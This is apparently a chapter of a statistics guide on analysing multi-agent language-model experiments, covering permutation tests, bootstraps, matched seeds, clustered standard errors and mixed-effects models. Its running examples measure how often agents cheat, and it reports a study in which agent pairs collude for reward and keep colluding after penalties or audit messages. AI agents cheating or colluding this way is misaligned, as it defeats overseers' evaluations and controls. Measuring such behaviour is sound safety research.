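Even with random assignment, the permutation test's null hypothesis is that the two models behave alike in every respect that affects the run results, not just that their average rates are equal. Suppose exactly one of model B's five agents cheats in every run, while each run of model A has a 20% chance that all five agents cheat and otherwise none do. Both models have an average rate of 20%. In 17% of experiments with eight runs per model, none of model A's agents would ever cheat, and the test would give p = 0.00016. The models do differ,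 but it would be wrong to conclude that model B cheats more on average.

Other tests have the same difficulty. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, simulated comparisons between groups with equal means. When one group was symmetric and the other was skewed and more variable, all the tests of means had about 10% false positives instead of 5%. Tests based on ranks, which many researchers prefer for skewed data, did worse when only one group was skewed, and larger samples made them worse still.

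Colas and colleagues also advise against the permutation test with fewer than ten runs per group, because their version of it produced too many false positives in very small samples. This warning doesn't apply to the exact test. When both groups come from the same distribution, as they did in that simulation, an exact test at the 0.05 level can't have more than 5% false positives, so the excess must come from their implementation, which used randomly drawn relabellings. With eight runs per model, a computer can go through all 12,870 relabellings. Random relabellings are useful when there are too many to list, and Hesterberg's rule is to count the observed data as one of them. If x of r random relabellings are at least as extreme as the data, the one-sided p-value is (x + 1) / (r + 1), which can never be zero.

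### The smallest p-value a design can reach

The number of runs limits how small the p-value from a permutation test can be. With n runs of each of two models, there are (2n)! / (n! × n!) ways to divide the 2n runs into two equal groups. The most extreme result is that every run of one model is worse than every run of the other. Only one division produces this result and one its mirror image, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2 divided by the number of divisions.

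| Runs per model | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.0002 |

With three runs in each group, a two-sided test that doesn't assume normality can't give a p-value below 0.10, however large the difference, so the result can never be significant at the 0.05 level. In the clone experiment, Zheng and colleagues got exactly 0.10 in two comparisons and reported them as exploratory. With four runs in each group, the result can be significant only if the two groups' results don't overlap. A t-test can give a smaller p-value with three runs in each group, but only by assuming normality, which three runs are too few to check.

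When misconduct is rare, the smallest possible p-value is higher, because many runs are tied at zero. Only four of the 16 runs in the example contain any cheating. Even if all four had belonged to model A, the p-value would have been 2 × 495 / 12,870, or 0.077, so no division of these 16 results between the two models could have been significant. With eight runs per model, a significant result requires at least five runs with cheating, and five are enough only if they all come from the same model (p = 0.026).

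Adding clean runs does not make it easier to show that two models differ. If both models misbehave at the same rate, each bad run in a large experiment with equally many runs per model is equally likely to come from either one. Five bad runs from the same model then give a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.063, so it takes six to get below 0.05.

### Resampling whole runs

A *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data. In the example, a computer draws eight of model A's runs at random, allowing repeats, does the same for model B, and records the difference between the averages. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Drawing whole runs keeps each run's agents together, so the method accounts for their dependence.

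With few runs, however, the bootstrap interval is too narrow, for two reasons that Hesterberg explains. First, the bootstrap treats the observed runs as the whole population and measures their spread around their own average. A sample always lies closer to its own average than to the true one. The usual variance formula corrects for this by dividing by n − 1, but the bootstrap in effect divides by n, so its standard error is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), which is 0.94 for eight runs and 0.82 for three. Second, the bootstrap interval ignores the uncertainty in the estimated spread. It extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side, but the t distribution for eight runs requires 2.36.

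Together, these two effects make an interval from eight runs about 22% too narrow. According to Hesterberg's figures for normally distributed data, a nominal 95% interval misses the true value about 15% of the time with five observations and 10% of the time with ten. In the example, the bootstrap interval for the difference runs from 0 to 57.5 points, compared with −8 to 63 for Welch's method. With slightly different data, the bootstrap interval would have excluded zero, and a reader would have taken the difference as established.

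Some researchers resample twice, first the runs and then the agents within each chosen run. This adds variation, but the amount depends on how much agents within a run differ, not on how few runs there are. If all agents in a run act alike, the second step changes nothing. For model A, it raises the standard error from 14.1 to 14.6 points, still below the 15.1 from the usual formula, and the multiplier remains too small. When agents within a run are nearly independent, the second step can make the interval too wide, because the run averages already include the variation among agents.

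A comparison of five runs with three in the clone experiment shows the problem in real data. The bootstrap over runs gave an interval from −0.83 to −0.05, and the version that also resampled agents gave −0.75 to −0.11. Both intervals exclude zero, but the exact permutation test gave p = 0.125.

The minimum number of runs for a bootstrap is a matter of judgement. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), a study of reinforcement learning, sets it at 20, and Colas and colleagues later raised it to 50. Hesterberg describes several corrections for small samples, such as drawing n − 1 runs instead of n, which corrects the standard error but not the multiplier that turns it into an interval. For a simple average, he sees no advantage in using a bootstrap standard error with the t distribution instead of the ordinary t interval. With eight runs, a t interval on the run averages, reported with the exact permutation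 p-value, is a better choice than the bootstrap. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities that have no simple formula, provided there are enough runs.

### Matched seeds

Much of the variation between runs may come from the seeds rather than the models. If both models run on the same seeds, the experimenter can subtract one model's result from the other's for each seed, which removes whatever the seed contributes to both.

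Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the formula. For n seeds,

variance of the paired difference = variance of the unpaired difference − (2/n) × covariance of the two results

If two models' results have equal variance and correlation ρ across seeds, pairing their runs by seed multiplies the standard error of the difference between their means by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves the standard error, and a negative correlation increases it.

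Sharma tested this in a simulated economy of 100 households, in which a learning algorithm set taxes with or without a universal basic income. In one version, wealth inequality under the two policies had a correlation of 0.96 across 22 seeds. The paired analysis estimated the basic income's effect on the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality on a scale from 0 to 1, at between −0.052 and −0.027. An analysis of the same runs that ignored the pairing gave a range of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

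Comparing conditions on the same seeds can be expected to help less in experiments with language models. In Sharma's simulator, the seed fixes everything that is random. *ERRAND* (2026), a study of agent memory, points out that a seed fixes only the environment when the model's text generation stays random, so repeating a seed can give a different result in the same environment. The study still compares conditions within each seed and runs both on the same machine. When the seed fixes only the environment, the environment's share of the variation limits how strongly the paired results can correlate.

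Pairing may not help if the correlation within pairs is weak. Eight pairs give only eight differences, so the standard error is multiplied by 2.36 to get a 95% interval, compared with 2.14 for two separate groups of eight with equal variances. Here, pairing narrows the interval only if the correlation is above about 0.18.

With n pairs, the permutation test compares the observed average difference with the averages under all 2ⁿ combinations of signs, because each difference could just as well have had the opposite sign if the models behave alike. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ, which is 0.063 for five pairs and 0.031 for six. Five matched seeds therefore can't produce a significant result at the 0.05 level, although five separate runs per model can.

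### Fifteen saved histories per model

Resuming a saved history under several conditions is a stronger form of pairing, because the continuations share everything up to that point. Cahyono did this with 15 histories of colluding pairs for each of three models. Continuations of the same history also faced the same sequence of tasks, so they differed only in the intervention and the randomness of text generation.

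Each history yields one difference between two conditions, for example in the share of episodes with collusion. Cahyono applies an *exact sign test* to these differences, the same coin-toss calculation used earlier to explain p-values. The test uses only the direction of each difference and drops ties, which are histories with the same result in both conditions.

Ties are common here because each continuation lasted only three to five episodes and many pairs colluded in all of them. Ties also mean that the same count can give different p-values. In two comparisons, collusion was lower in 6 of 15 histories, but one gave p = 0.031 and the other p = 0.51. For most comparisons, Cahyono gives only the p-value and the number of histories that changed in the main direction, but the other counts can be calculated from these.

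| Intervention | Model | Lower | Same | Higher | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents told that the reward has stopped | GPT-6-Luna | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0.11 |
| Penalty without explanation | GPT-6-Luna | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0.51 |
| Penalty with audit message | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6 | 9 | 0 | 0.031 |
| Reward objective also removed from the instructions | GPT-6-Luna | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The first row shows how to recover the missing counts from the p-value. If eight of ten changed histories went down and two went up, the probability of at most two going up, when either direction is equally likely, is (1 + 10 + 45) / 1,024. Doubling it gives a two-sided p-value of 0.11. With eight still going down, p would be 0.039 if one went up and 0.23 if three did, so only two matches the reported value. Readers don't need this calculation when a paper reports all three counts, as Cahyono does for the comparison in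 the last row.

The sign test ignores the size of each change. Collusion among GPT-6-Luna's agents was 83% when the reward continued, 78% when it stopped without notice and 56% when the agents were told it had stopped. The audit message lowered DeepSeek's collusion from 100% to 82%. Only DeepSeek's smaller drop is significant, because collusion rose in none of its histories. A test that flips the signs of the actual differences would also use their sizes.

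Comparing runs within each history also avoids counting the same history twice. With the reward continuing, Cahyono replaced one member of each colluding GPT-6-Luna pair with a fresh agent and checked whether collusion formed again within five episodes. It did in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were fresh. The 30 runs came from only 15 histories, each used twice, once for each agent replaced, so they are not 30 independent observations. Collusion returned sooner with a colluder present in 10 of the 15 histories (p = 0.039, which implies that it returned later in two and at the same time in three). For Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, collusion returned in 13 of 15 runs with a colluder present, compared with 4 of 15 without one, and it returned sooner in 12 of 15 histories (p = 0.003). DeepSeek's agents colluded again in all 15 runs in both conditions, so that count could not show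 an effect of keeping a colluder.

Cahyono could not use pairing to test whether collusion is more persistent when it begins with an explicit agreement, because collusion with and without an agreement occurred in different histories. Instead, Cahyono compared the two groups of histories with a permutation test on the average of each history. When Gemini agents lost the record of their past chat, they still colluded in 96% of episodes in the five histories with an agreement, compared with 22% in the ten without one (p < 0.001).

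Cahyono bootstraps the confidence intervals by resampling histories, keeping all runs of a history together. The history is the right unit to resample, but with only 15 histories the intervals are still about 12% too narrow by Hesterberg's two corrections. Where all 15 histories had collusion in every episode, the interval has zero width because every resample gives 100%. The exact tests don't have these problems, but with so many tests, a few would be significant by chance alone.

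### Do run averages waste information?

When runs are of equal size, replacing the five agents in each run with their average loses little precision, even though the average doesn't record which agents cheated. This holds even if the agents are independent.

If the agents within a run are dependent, analyzing them individually has no advantage over analyzing run averages for estimating the overall rate. The individual analysis would have to estimate the intraclass correlation from the same eight runs, and the standard estimate of that correlation gives the same standard error as the run averages.

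When agents crash or drop out, runs can end up with different numbers of agents. An average over runs then gives a run with two remaining agents as much weight as a run with ten, although the smaller run's average is less precise. The average over runs can also differ from the average over all agents, so the experimenter has to decide which one answers the question.

Run averages also hide differences between agents in the same run. Suppose that two of the five agents have a private channel and the experimenter wants to know whether they cheat more than the other three. The experimenter can subtract the share of cheats among the three from the share among the two, which still gives one number per run. Each run then serves as its own control, and a t-test or a sign-flipping test on these differences works as it does for matched seeds. Analyzing individual agents becomes worthwhile when several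 such characteristics matter at once, or when they vary too irregularly to fit into a single difference.

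## When can clustered standard errors be trusted?

A regression on individual agents can include several explanatory variables, such as the model, the agent's role and whether it had a private channel. Its usual standard errors assume that all agents are independent. A *clustered standard error* doesn't change the regression's estimates, but it allows the outcomes of agents in the same run to be correlated in any way. It still assumes that different runs are independent. Its mathematical justification also assumes many clusters, which here are runs, and most experiments on groups of agents have few.

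### From residuals to a standard error

In the example, a regression of cheating on the model estimates two averages, 30% for model A and 2.5% for model B, and so a difference of 27.5 points. The clustered standard error of that difference takes four steps:

1. Subtract the model's average from each agent's outcome (1 for cheating, 0 for honest). These differences are the *residuals*. For model A, an agent that cheated has a residual of 0.7 and an honest one has −0.3.
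2. Add up the residuals within each run. Model A's first three runs have sums of 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5, and the other five have −1.5 each.
3. Square these sums and add them. This gives 32 for model A and 0.875 for model B.
4. Divide by the square of the number of agents per model, 40² = 1,600, and take the square root. The result is 0.143, or 14.3 points.

Clustered standard errors account for dependence by adding the residuals within each run before squaring. If agents acted independently, positive and negative residuals in a run would tend to cancel. In model A's first run, all five residuals are 0.7, so the square of their sum (12.25) is five times the sum of their squares (2.45). Squaring each agent's residual separately would give a standard error of only 7.7 points.

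With more explanatory variables, the same calculation uses matrices:

variance = (X′X)⁻¹ × [sum over runs of X_g′ e_g e_g′ X_g] × (X′X)⁻¹

Here X is the table of explanatory variables with one row per agent, X_g contains the rows for run g, and e_g contains that run's residuals. Statisticians call this a *sandwich* formula because two identical factors enclose the middle one. The middle factor contains the squared sums, and multiplying by the outer factors takes the place of dividing by the number of agents.

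Each run contributes only one squared sum to the middle factor. A single square is a very imprecise estimate of how much runs vary, but the errors average out over hundreds of runs. The method therefore needs many runs, however many agents each one contains.

### Miller's formula for language models

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, introduced clustered standard errors to the evaluation of language models. The clusters are groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage or the same question in several languages. On three benchmarks, clustering multiplied the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores by 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05. The largest increase was on DROP, a reading test whose 9,622 questions cover only 588 passages.

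Miller starts with the variance for independent questions and adds the product of the residuals for every pair of questions in the same cluster. This is nearly the same as adding up the residuals in each cluster and squaring the sums, because the square of a sum consists of the individual squares and the products of all pairs. If outcomes within clusters are uncorrelated, the products roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error.

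Miller multiplies the standard error by 1.96 to get a 95% interval. This is reasonable for the three benchmarks, which have between 250 and 1,045 clusters. For model A's eight runs, the same method gives a standard error of 14.2 points and an interval from 2% to 58%. The t interval on the eight run averages is wider, from −6% to 66%. Miller's formula has no correction for a small number of clusters, but later work on multi-agent systems has used such corrections from survey statistics and econometrics.

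### Four versions of the standard error

Bell and McCaffrey (2002), in *Bias Reduction in Standard Errors for Linear Regression with Multi-Stage Samples*, explain why the uncorrected formula tends to give clustered standard errors that are too small. A regression is fitted to the data, so its residuals are usually smaller than the true errors. They also tend to be less correlated within a cluster.

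The bootstrap over runs has the same flaw, because runs lie closer to their own average than to the true rate. With eight equally variable runs, the squared distances are on average 7/8 as large as they should be.

The common versions of the formula differ in how they correct for this:

- CR0 uses the residuals as they are.
- CR1 multiplies the variance by G(N − 1) / [(G − 1)(N − k)], where G is the number of runs, N the number of agents and k the number of coefficients. Much statistical software uses it by default.
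- CR2 enlarges each run's residuals according to how strongly that run influenced the fit. It multiplies them by (I − H_g)^(−1/2), where H_g measures this influence and I is the identity matrix.
- CR3 makes a stronger correction, (I − H_g)⁻¹. It is equivalent to leaving out each run in turn and measuring how far the estimate moves.

In the example, each run supplies one eighth of its model's data. CR2 therefore multiplies the variance by 8/7, and CR3 multiplies it by (8/7)².

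| Method | Variance multiplied by | Standard error (points) | Multiplier for 95% | Interval for the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents treated as independent | – | 7.7 | 1.96 | 12 to 43 |
| CR0 | 1 | 14.3 | 1.96 | −1 to 56 |
| CR1 | 1.08 | 14.9 | 2.13 | −4 to 59 |
| CR2 | 1.14 | 15.3 | 2.14 | −5 to 60 |
| CR3 | 1.31 | 16.4 | 2.13 | −7 to 62 |

(Some authors multiply the CR3 variance by (G − 1)/G, which gives 15.9 points here.)

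CR1 corrects too little because its correction factor is based on all 16 runs, although each model's average depends on only eight. CR2 gives exactly the same standard error as Welch's t-test on the run averages. Clustering therefore has no advantage over testing the run averages in a simple comparison of two models with runs of equal size.

The choice between versions of the clustered standard error matters less as the number of runs grows. In a balanced comparison, the CR3 standard error is 50% larger than CR0 with three runs per model, 14% larger with eight and 1% larger with 100.

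### Degrees of freedom

With few runs, the variance estimate is uncertain, so the interval needs a larger multiplier than 1.96. This multiplier comes from a t distribution and depends on its *degrees of freedom*, which express how much information went into the variance estimate.

Software commonly uses G − 1 degrees of freedom, or 15 for the example. Bell and McCaffrey calculate them from the design instead, with an approximation named after the statistician Franklin Satterthwaite:

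degrees of freedom = 2 × (mean of the variance estimate)² / (variance of the variance estimate)

For normally distributed errors, they show that the variance estimate behaves like a weighted sum of independent squared normal variables. The degrees of freedom equal the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. This ratio equals the number of weights when they are all equal and is close to 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest.

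The example has 14 equal weights, seven for each model, so it has 14 degrees of freedom, close to the default of 15. Suppose instead that the experimenter had run model A twice and model B 14 times. There would still be 16 runs, but most of the uncertainty would come from model A, whose variance estimate would depend on the difference between two runs. The formula would give 1.3 degrees of freedom, and the multiplier for a 95% interval would be about 7.5, compared with 2.13 for the default 15 degrees of freedom.

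This calculation normally assumes that all errors have the same variance. In the example, the variance between runs is 37 times as large for model A as for model B, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from model A's eight runs rather than from all 16. Welch's test estimates the two variances separately and gives 7.4 degrees of freedom. Its interval, from −8 to 63 points, is wider than the CR2 interval in the table, although the standard error is the same.

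### Few runs of one model

The most serious failure occurs when one condition has a single run. Suppose the experimenter had only model A's first run, in which all five agents cheated, and all eight runs of model B. Model A's average would be 100% and its residuals all zero, so the formula would treat model A's rate as known exactly. CR1 would put the difference at 97.5 points with a standard error of 2.5. CR2 and CR3 would require division by zero.

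MacKinnon and Webb (2017), in *The Wild Bootstrap for Few (Treated) Clusters*, study this problem when either all observations in a cluster are treated or none are, as in an experiment where each run uses a single model. In their simulations of 14 clusters with 200 observations each, CR1 produced far too many false positives when only one cluster was treated or only one was untreated. The excess was much smaller when the clusters were split about evenly.

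Clusters of very different sizes cause a similar problem. *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?* (MacKinnon, 2025) compares two samples that each have 19 clusters of 500 observations and one further cluster. The extra cluster hardly matters if it has 10 observations, but if it has 10,000, it holds more than half of the data. The estimate then depends mostly on that cluster, so inference is likely to be very poor. In an agent experiment, one run with hundreds of agents would have the same effect if the many other runs had five agents each.

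MacKinnon therefore recommends checking how much each cluster influences the coefficient of interest. One summary is the *effective number of clusters*, which equals the actual number when all clusters have the same influence and falls as their influence becomes more uneven. With 50 clusters, an effective number of 48.7 would be reassuring, but 11.7 would be a warning.

### The wild cluster bootstrap

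The *wild cluster bootstrap* avoids a fixed multiplier. It creates artificial data in which the effect is absent and checks how often they produce a t-statistic as large as the real one. For the example, the usual version works as follows:

1. Fit the regression and divide the difference by its CR1 standard error. This gives t = 27.5 / 14.9, or 1.85.
2. Fit the regression again under the assumption that the models do not differ. Every agent now has the same predicted cheating rate, 13/80 or 16.25%. Save the residuals.
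3. Toss a coin for each run. On heads, keep the residuals of its five agents. On tails, reverse the signs of all five.
4. Add these residuals to the predicted rate to create an artificial data set.
5. Calculate the t-statistic for the artificial data as in step 1.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times. The p-value is the share of artificial t-statistics at least as far from zero as 1.85.

Reversing the signs for a whole run preserves the dependence between its agents. Sixteen runs have 65,536 combinations of signs, few enough to try them all, and the resulting p-value is 0.11. The exact permutation test gave 0.20.

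The two tests differ because the bootstrap treats errors in either direction as equally plausible. When it flips the sign of the residuals from model A's first run, that run's cheating rate falls from 100% to an impossible −67.5%. The permutation test only rearranges observed results, so it is more credible for such lopsided data.

### How few clusters are enough?

Cameron, Gelbach and Douglas Miller proposed the method in 2008. Their simulations found that it worked well with as few as five clusters, and applied researchers later used it with five to 19. Canay, Santos and Shaikh report these figures in *The Wild Bootstrap with a “Small” Number of “Large” Clusters* (2021) and point out that the existing theory covered only a large number of clusters.

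With very few clusters, choosing each cluster's sign by coin toss produces too few different data sets. Five clusters allow 32 combinations of signs, but reversing every sign leaves the absolute t-statistic unchanged, so it can take at most 16 different values. If the observed value is the largest, the p-value is 0 when only larger values count and 0.0625 when ties count too. These p-values fall on either side of 0.05, and the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

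MacKinnon and Webb therefore recommend weights with more than two possible values when there are 11 clusters or fewer. MacKinnon also recommends Webb's six-point distribution for such cases, which multiplies each cluster's residuals by ±√0.5, ±1 or ±√1.5 with equal probability. Five clusters then have 7,776 possible combinations of weights. This makes the p-values finer, but the information about how runs vary still comes from only five clusters.

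Canay and colleagues study the bootstrap with a small, fixed number of clusters and many observations in each. They prove that it controls false positives if, among other conditions, the explanatory variables have a similar distribution in every cluster. The false-positive rate stays within the intended level when the bootstrap compares estimates without dividing them by a standard error. When it compares t-statistics instead, the rate can exceed that level, by at most about 0.8 percentage points with eight or more clusters.

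A comparison of two models usually violates the main condition. Every agent in a run uses the same model, so the variable "model A" is 1 throughout some clusters and 0 throughout the others. Canay and colleagues note that their conditions are hard to meet whenever a treatment is constant within clusters. Matched seeds fit better, because each cluster then combines one run of each model on the same seed and contains both models in equal numbers. Even then, ten agents per cluster is far fewer than the large number the theory assumes.

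The bootstrap also fails when only one or two clusters are treated, and the direction of the error depends on the version. The *restricted* version described above assumes no effect when it computes the residuals. With one treated cluster, its artificial t-statistics bunch around the observed t-statistic and its negative, so the p-value is almost never small. The *unrestricted* version takes its residuals from the full regression. When only one cluster is treated, that cluster's residuals sum to zero, so the artificial t-statistics vary too little and false positives are very common. In MacKinnon and Webb's simulations with 14 clusters, the unrestricted version worked very well when six to eight were treated.

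MacKinnon and Webb suggest another version for few treated clusters. It tosses a coin for each observation instead of each cluster but still computes the t-statistic with a clustered standard error. This often worked well with two treated clusters and sometimes with one, provided all clusters were of similar size. With only one run of a model, the method can't measure how much that model varies between runs and has to infer this from the other model. That would be risky in the example, where model B hardly varies at all.

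### An example with 12 classes

MacKinnon uses data from a study of 627 female students in 12 economics classes to show how much the choice of method can matter. The study tested whether visits from successful women who had majored in economics at the same university made students more likely to take another economics course. The women visited four of the classes.

The estimated effect was 13.9 percentage points. CR1 gave a 95% interval from 2.5 to 25.3 points and a p-value of 0.021. CR3 gave an interval from −0.3 to 28.1 points and a p-value of 0.055. In a logistic regression, which models the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, switching from CR1 to CR3 also raised the p-value, from 0.017 to 0.047.

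To find out which method to trust, MacKinnon generated artificial outcomes for the same 12 classes in which the visits had no effect. A good test should find a significant effect in 5% of such data sets. In another check, MacKinnon kept the real outcomes and assigned an invented treatment at random.

| Method | False positives, independent students | False positives, correlation of 0.25 within classes | False positives, invented treatment |
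|---|---|---|---|
| CR1 | 12.1% | 10.1% | 18.7% |
| CR3 | 4.4% | 2.4% | 9.3% |
| Restricted wild cluster bootstrap, improved version | 6.3% | 5.2% | 6.1% |

CR1 is unreliable here. CR3's false-positive rate was below 5% in two checks and above 5% in the third. The bootstrap's rate stayed closest to 5% overall. The bootstrap p-value for the real data was 0.040, so the evidence for an effect is borderline, which would not have been apparent from the CR1 result.

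An experimenter with agents can run the same kind of check before collecting data, using a layout of runs and agents and a plausible guess about how cheating clusters. Simulating the expected pattern of many clean runs and a few very bad ones is more informative than simulating normally distributed errors.

MacKinnon generally advises against CR1 unless there are many well-balanced clusters. The alternatives are CR3, a version of CR3 with degrees of freedom calculated separately for each coefficient, and the wild cluster bootstrap. He warns that all methods can become less reliable when treated clusters are much more variable than the others, and that the wild cluster bootstrap is affected most. The large gap in variability between models A and B is therefore another reason to distrust the bootstrap's p-value of 0.11.

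### Eight studies of multi-agent systems

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) applies these corrections in an audit of research on whether teams of communicating language model agents answer more accurately than a single model. The main analysis has 474 comparisons, drawn from eight studies, in which the single model could draw several answers or had a matched budget. Comparisons from the same study often share a baseline, a model and test questions, so the standard error is clustered by study and is based on eight clusters rather than 474 independent observations.

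The analysis has to assume how strongly the team's errors and the single model's errors correlate across questions. If the correlation is zero, the ordinary 95% interval for the difference in log odds runs from −0.301 to −0.087, where negative values mean that teams did worse. With CR2 and 6.2 degrees of freedom, the interval runs from −0.329 to −0.059 and is 26% wider. The standard error is about 0.055 in both cases, so almost all of the widening comes from the number it is multiplied by, which rises from 1.96 to 2.43.

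The headline estimate, which assumes a correlation of 0.5, is −0.195, with a CR2 interval from −0.323 to −0.067. This corresponds to odds of a correct answer about 18% lower for teams. The wild cluster bootstrap gives p = 2/256, or 0.008, which is the smallest p-value possible when a coin toss sets the sign for each of eight clusters. The p-value is this small because the average difference is negative in all eight studies, so the test adds little evidence beyond that agreement.

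The result also depends on which studies and comparisons are treated as independent. Treating the two studies that share authors as one cluster changes the CR2 interval to −0.333 to −0.040 and the p-value to 0.021. A stricter check assumes that the sampling errors of all comparisons within a study are correlated, which changes how the analysis weights them. The upper limit rises to +0.007 at a correlation of 0.5 and to +0.059 at 0.8, so both intervals include zero.

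The evidence that teams did worse in these studies is therefore fairly good but not conclusive. Clustering also cannot correct for how the studies were chosen. Six of the nine studies in the full audit express scepticism about multi-agent systems, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi does not treat the nine as a random sample of the literature.

### Clustering by run and by scenario

Agents can resemble each other because they belong to the same run or because they face the same scenario. If each run has only one scenario, runs are nested within scenarios, and clustering by scenario allows for both kinds of dependence because all agents from one run are in the same cluster.

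Suppose the example had used four scenarios, with runs 1 and 2 of both models in the first scenario, runs 3 and 4 in the second, and so on. The differences in cheating between the models would be 80, 30, 0 and 0 points. Their average would still be 27.5 points, but its standard error would be 18.9 points. With a multiplier of 3.18 for three degrees of freedom, the interval would run from −33 to 88 points. We could conclude almost nothing from these data about how the models compare across scenarios of this kind.

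*Two-way clustering* is necessary when runs and scenarios cross, for example when every run consists of the same ten episodes and each episode has a different scenario. Two agents in one run then share a history, while agents in different runs share the difficulty of each scenario. The formula adds the variance from clustering by run to the variance from clustering by scenario. It then subtracts the variance from clustering by each combination of run and scenario, which would otherwise count twice:

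variance = variance by run + variance by scenario − variance by run and scenario together

If the three standard errors are 6, 5 and 3 points, the two-way standard error is √(36 + 25 − 9), or 7.2 points. The subtraction can leave a very small or negative variance, so MacKinnon recommends using the largest of the two-way standard error and the two one-way standard errors. Two-way clustering also needs enough clusters in both directions.

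When it is unclear whether to cluster by run or by a larger unit, MacKinnon advises using the larger unit if this noticeably increases the standard error. A decrease is not a good reason to switch, because a standard error estimated from only a few large clusters may be too small by chance.

### Choosing between clustering and a run-level test

If one number per run can answer the question, as in most comparisons of two models, use a run-level test.

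For questions that involve several characteristics of individual agents, we recommend a clustered regression with CR2 standard errors and Bell–McCaffrey degrees of freedom, checked against a restricted wild cluster bootstrap. A reasonable minimum is five runs of similar size in every condition and about five degrees of freedom for the coefficient of interest. An experiment that falls short of either needs more runs or a simpler question that a run-level test can answer.

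## What do mixed-effects models add, and when do they fail?

A *mixed-effects model* describes the dependence between agents, whereas a clustered standard error only allows for it. The model estimates the effects that interest the experimenter, such as the effect of changing the language model, but it also gives each run its own effect and estimates how much these effects vary between runs. This makes it more flexible than a test on run averages, but with few runs it can fail in ways that are easy to miss in the software's output.

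### A logistic model with an effect for each run

Let p_ij be the probability that agent i in run j cheats. A logistic model works with the log-odds of this probability, ln[p / (1 − p)]. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 1.8% has log-odds of −4. Every log-odds value corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, so the model can't produce a negative cheating rate. For the example, it is

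log-odds of p_ij = α + βA_j + u_j, with u_j drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

- A_j is 1 if run j uses model A and 0 if it uses model B.
- α is the log-odds of cheating in a run of model B whose own effect is zero.
- β is the difference between the models. It is a *fixed effect*, a single number that applies to all runs, and e^β is the odds ratio.
- u_j is the *random intercept* of run j. It raises or lowers the log-odds of all five agents in that run by the same amount.

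Given u_j, the model treats the five agents as independent. When u_j is not held fixed, they are correlated because they share it, and a larger σ makes them more alike.

Maximum likelihood estimates are the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. In the example, they are roughly α = −7.8, β = 5.0 and σ = 4.2. A likelihood-ratio test of β gives p = 0.11, the same as Welch's t-test on the run averages. The estimate of σ is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 15.

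A larger experiment needs more terms. If agents have roles, the runs use several scenarios and each run has several episodes, the model for episode t might be

log-odds of p_ijt = α + βA_j + γR_ij + δt + s_k + u_j + a_ij

Here R_ij is 1 if the agent has a particular role, such as reviewer, and δ is the change from one episode to the next. The random effect for scenario k is s_k, and the random effect for the agent is a_ij, which accounts for the resemblance among that agent's episodes. Each random effect has its own standard deviation to estimate. If every scenario has only one run, the data can't separate s_k from u_j. Under the agent effect, episodes 1 and 2 are no more alike than episodes 1 and 20, which is doubtful when agents remember what they have just done.

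### Three gains over run averages

First, a mixed-effects model can estimate the effects of several characteristics of individual agents together. Subtracting one group's cheating rate from the other's within each run works for a single characteristic, such as having a private channel, but becomes awkward if the agents with the channel also tend to have a certain role.

Mixed models also weight runs of unequal size sensibly. *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome* (Thompson, Leyrat and colleagues, 2022) simulated medical trials with a total of 8 to 30 clusters, such as clinics. The best mixed model had on average 10% more power than a test on unweighted cluster summaries when cluster sizes varied strongly, but 2% less when they were equal. Most agent experiments have equal groups by design, so they would not gain power this way unless many agents crash.

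Finally, the mixed-effects model splits the variation between levels. On the log-odds scale, the share of variation between runs is σ² / (σ² + 3.29), where 3.29 is the variance of the standard logistic distribution. In the example, this share is 0.84. It is not comparable with model A's intraclass correlation of 0.73, which is on the probability scale and covers only that model.

NIST's work on statistical models for AI evaluation shows how such a split can reveal differences that an average score hides. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the publication by Keller and colleagues, describes data from 22 language models on three question sets: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, a set of models scored about 83% on average. One task has questions about simple tables, and the other involves judging whether an argument is logically valid. On the table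 task, the models were more consistent across repeated answers to the same question, but their performance varied more from question to question.

The mixed models also gave narrower confidence intervals than simple averages when estimating accuracy across a broader population of similar questions, though the estimates themselves were similar. NIST attributes part of this precision to additional assumptions. GPQA-Diamond alone has 198 questions for estimating how much questions vary and checking those assumptions, whereas an experiment with eight runs per model has very little data for either.

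### The typical run and the average over runs

A mixed model implies two misconduct rates. Suppose α is −4 and σ is 3. In a *typical run*, whose random effect is zero, the probability of cheating is 1.8%. The *average over runs* is 12.6%, seven times as high.

The gap arises because equal steps in log-odds are not equal steps in probability. A run one standard deviation above the typical run has log-odds of −1, or 27% cheating, while a run one standard deviation below has log-odds of −7, or 0.1%. The first is 25 percentage points above the typical run and the second is less than two points below it, so high-cheating runs raise the average more than low-cheating runs lower it.

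Getting the exact average requires integrating over the distribution of u_j, which software can do by simulation. Thompson and colleagues use an approximation for converting effects that also works here:

log-odds of the average rate ≈ log-odds of the typical rate / √(1 + 0.346σ²)

With −4 and 3 it gives −1.97, or 12.2%.

In the example, the choice changes the comparison between the models drastically:

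| | Model A | Model B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical run, from the fitted model | 5.6% | 0.04% | about 140 |
| Average over runs, from the fitted model | 27% | 4.3% | about 6 |
| Observed share of agents | 30% | 2.5% | 12 |

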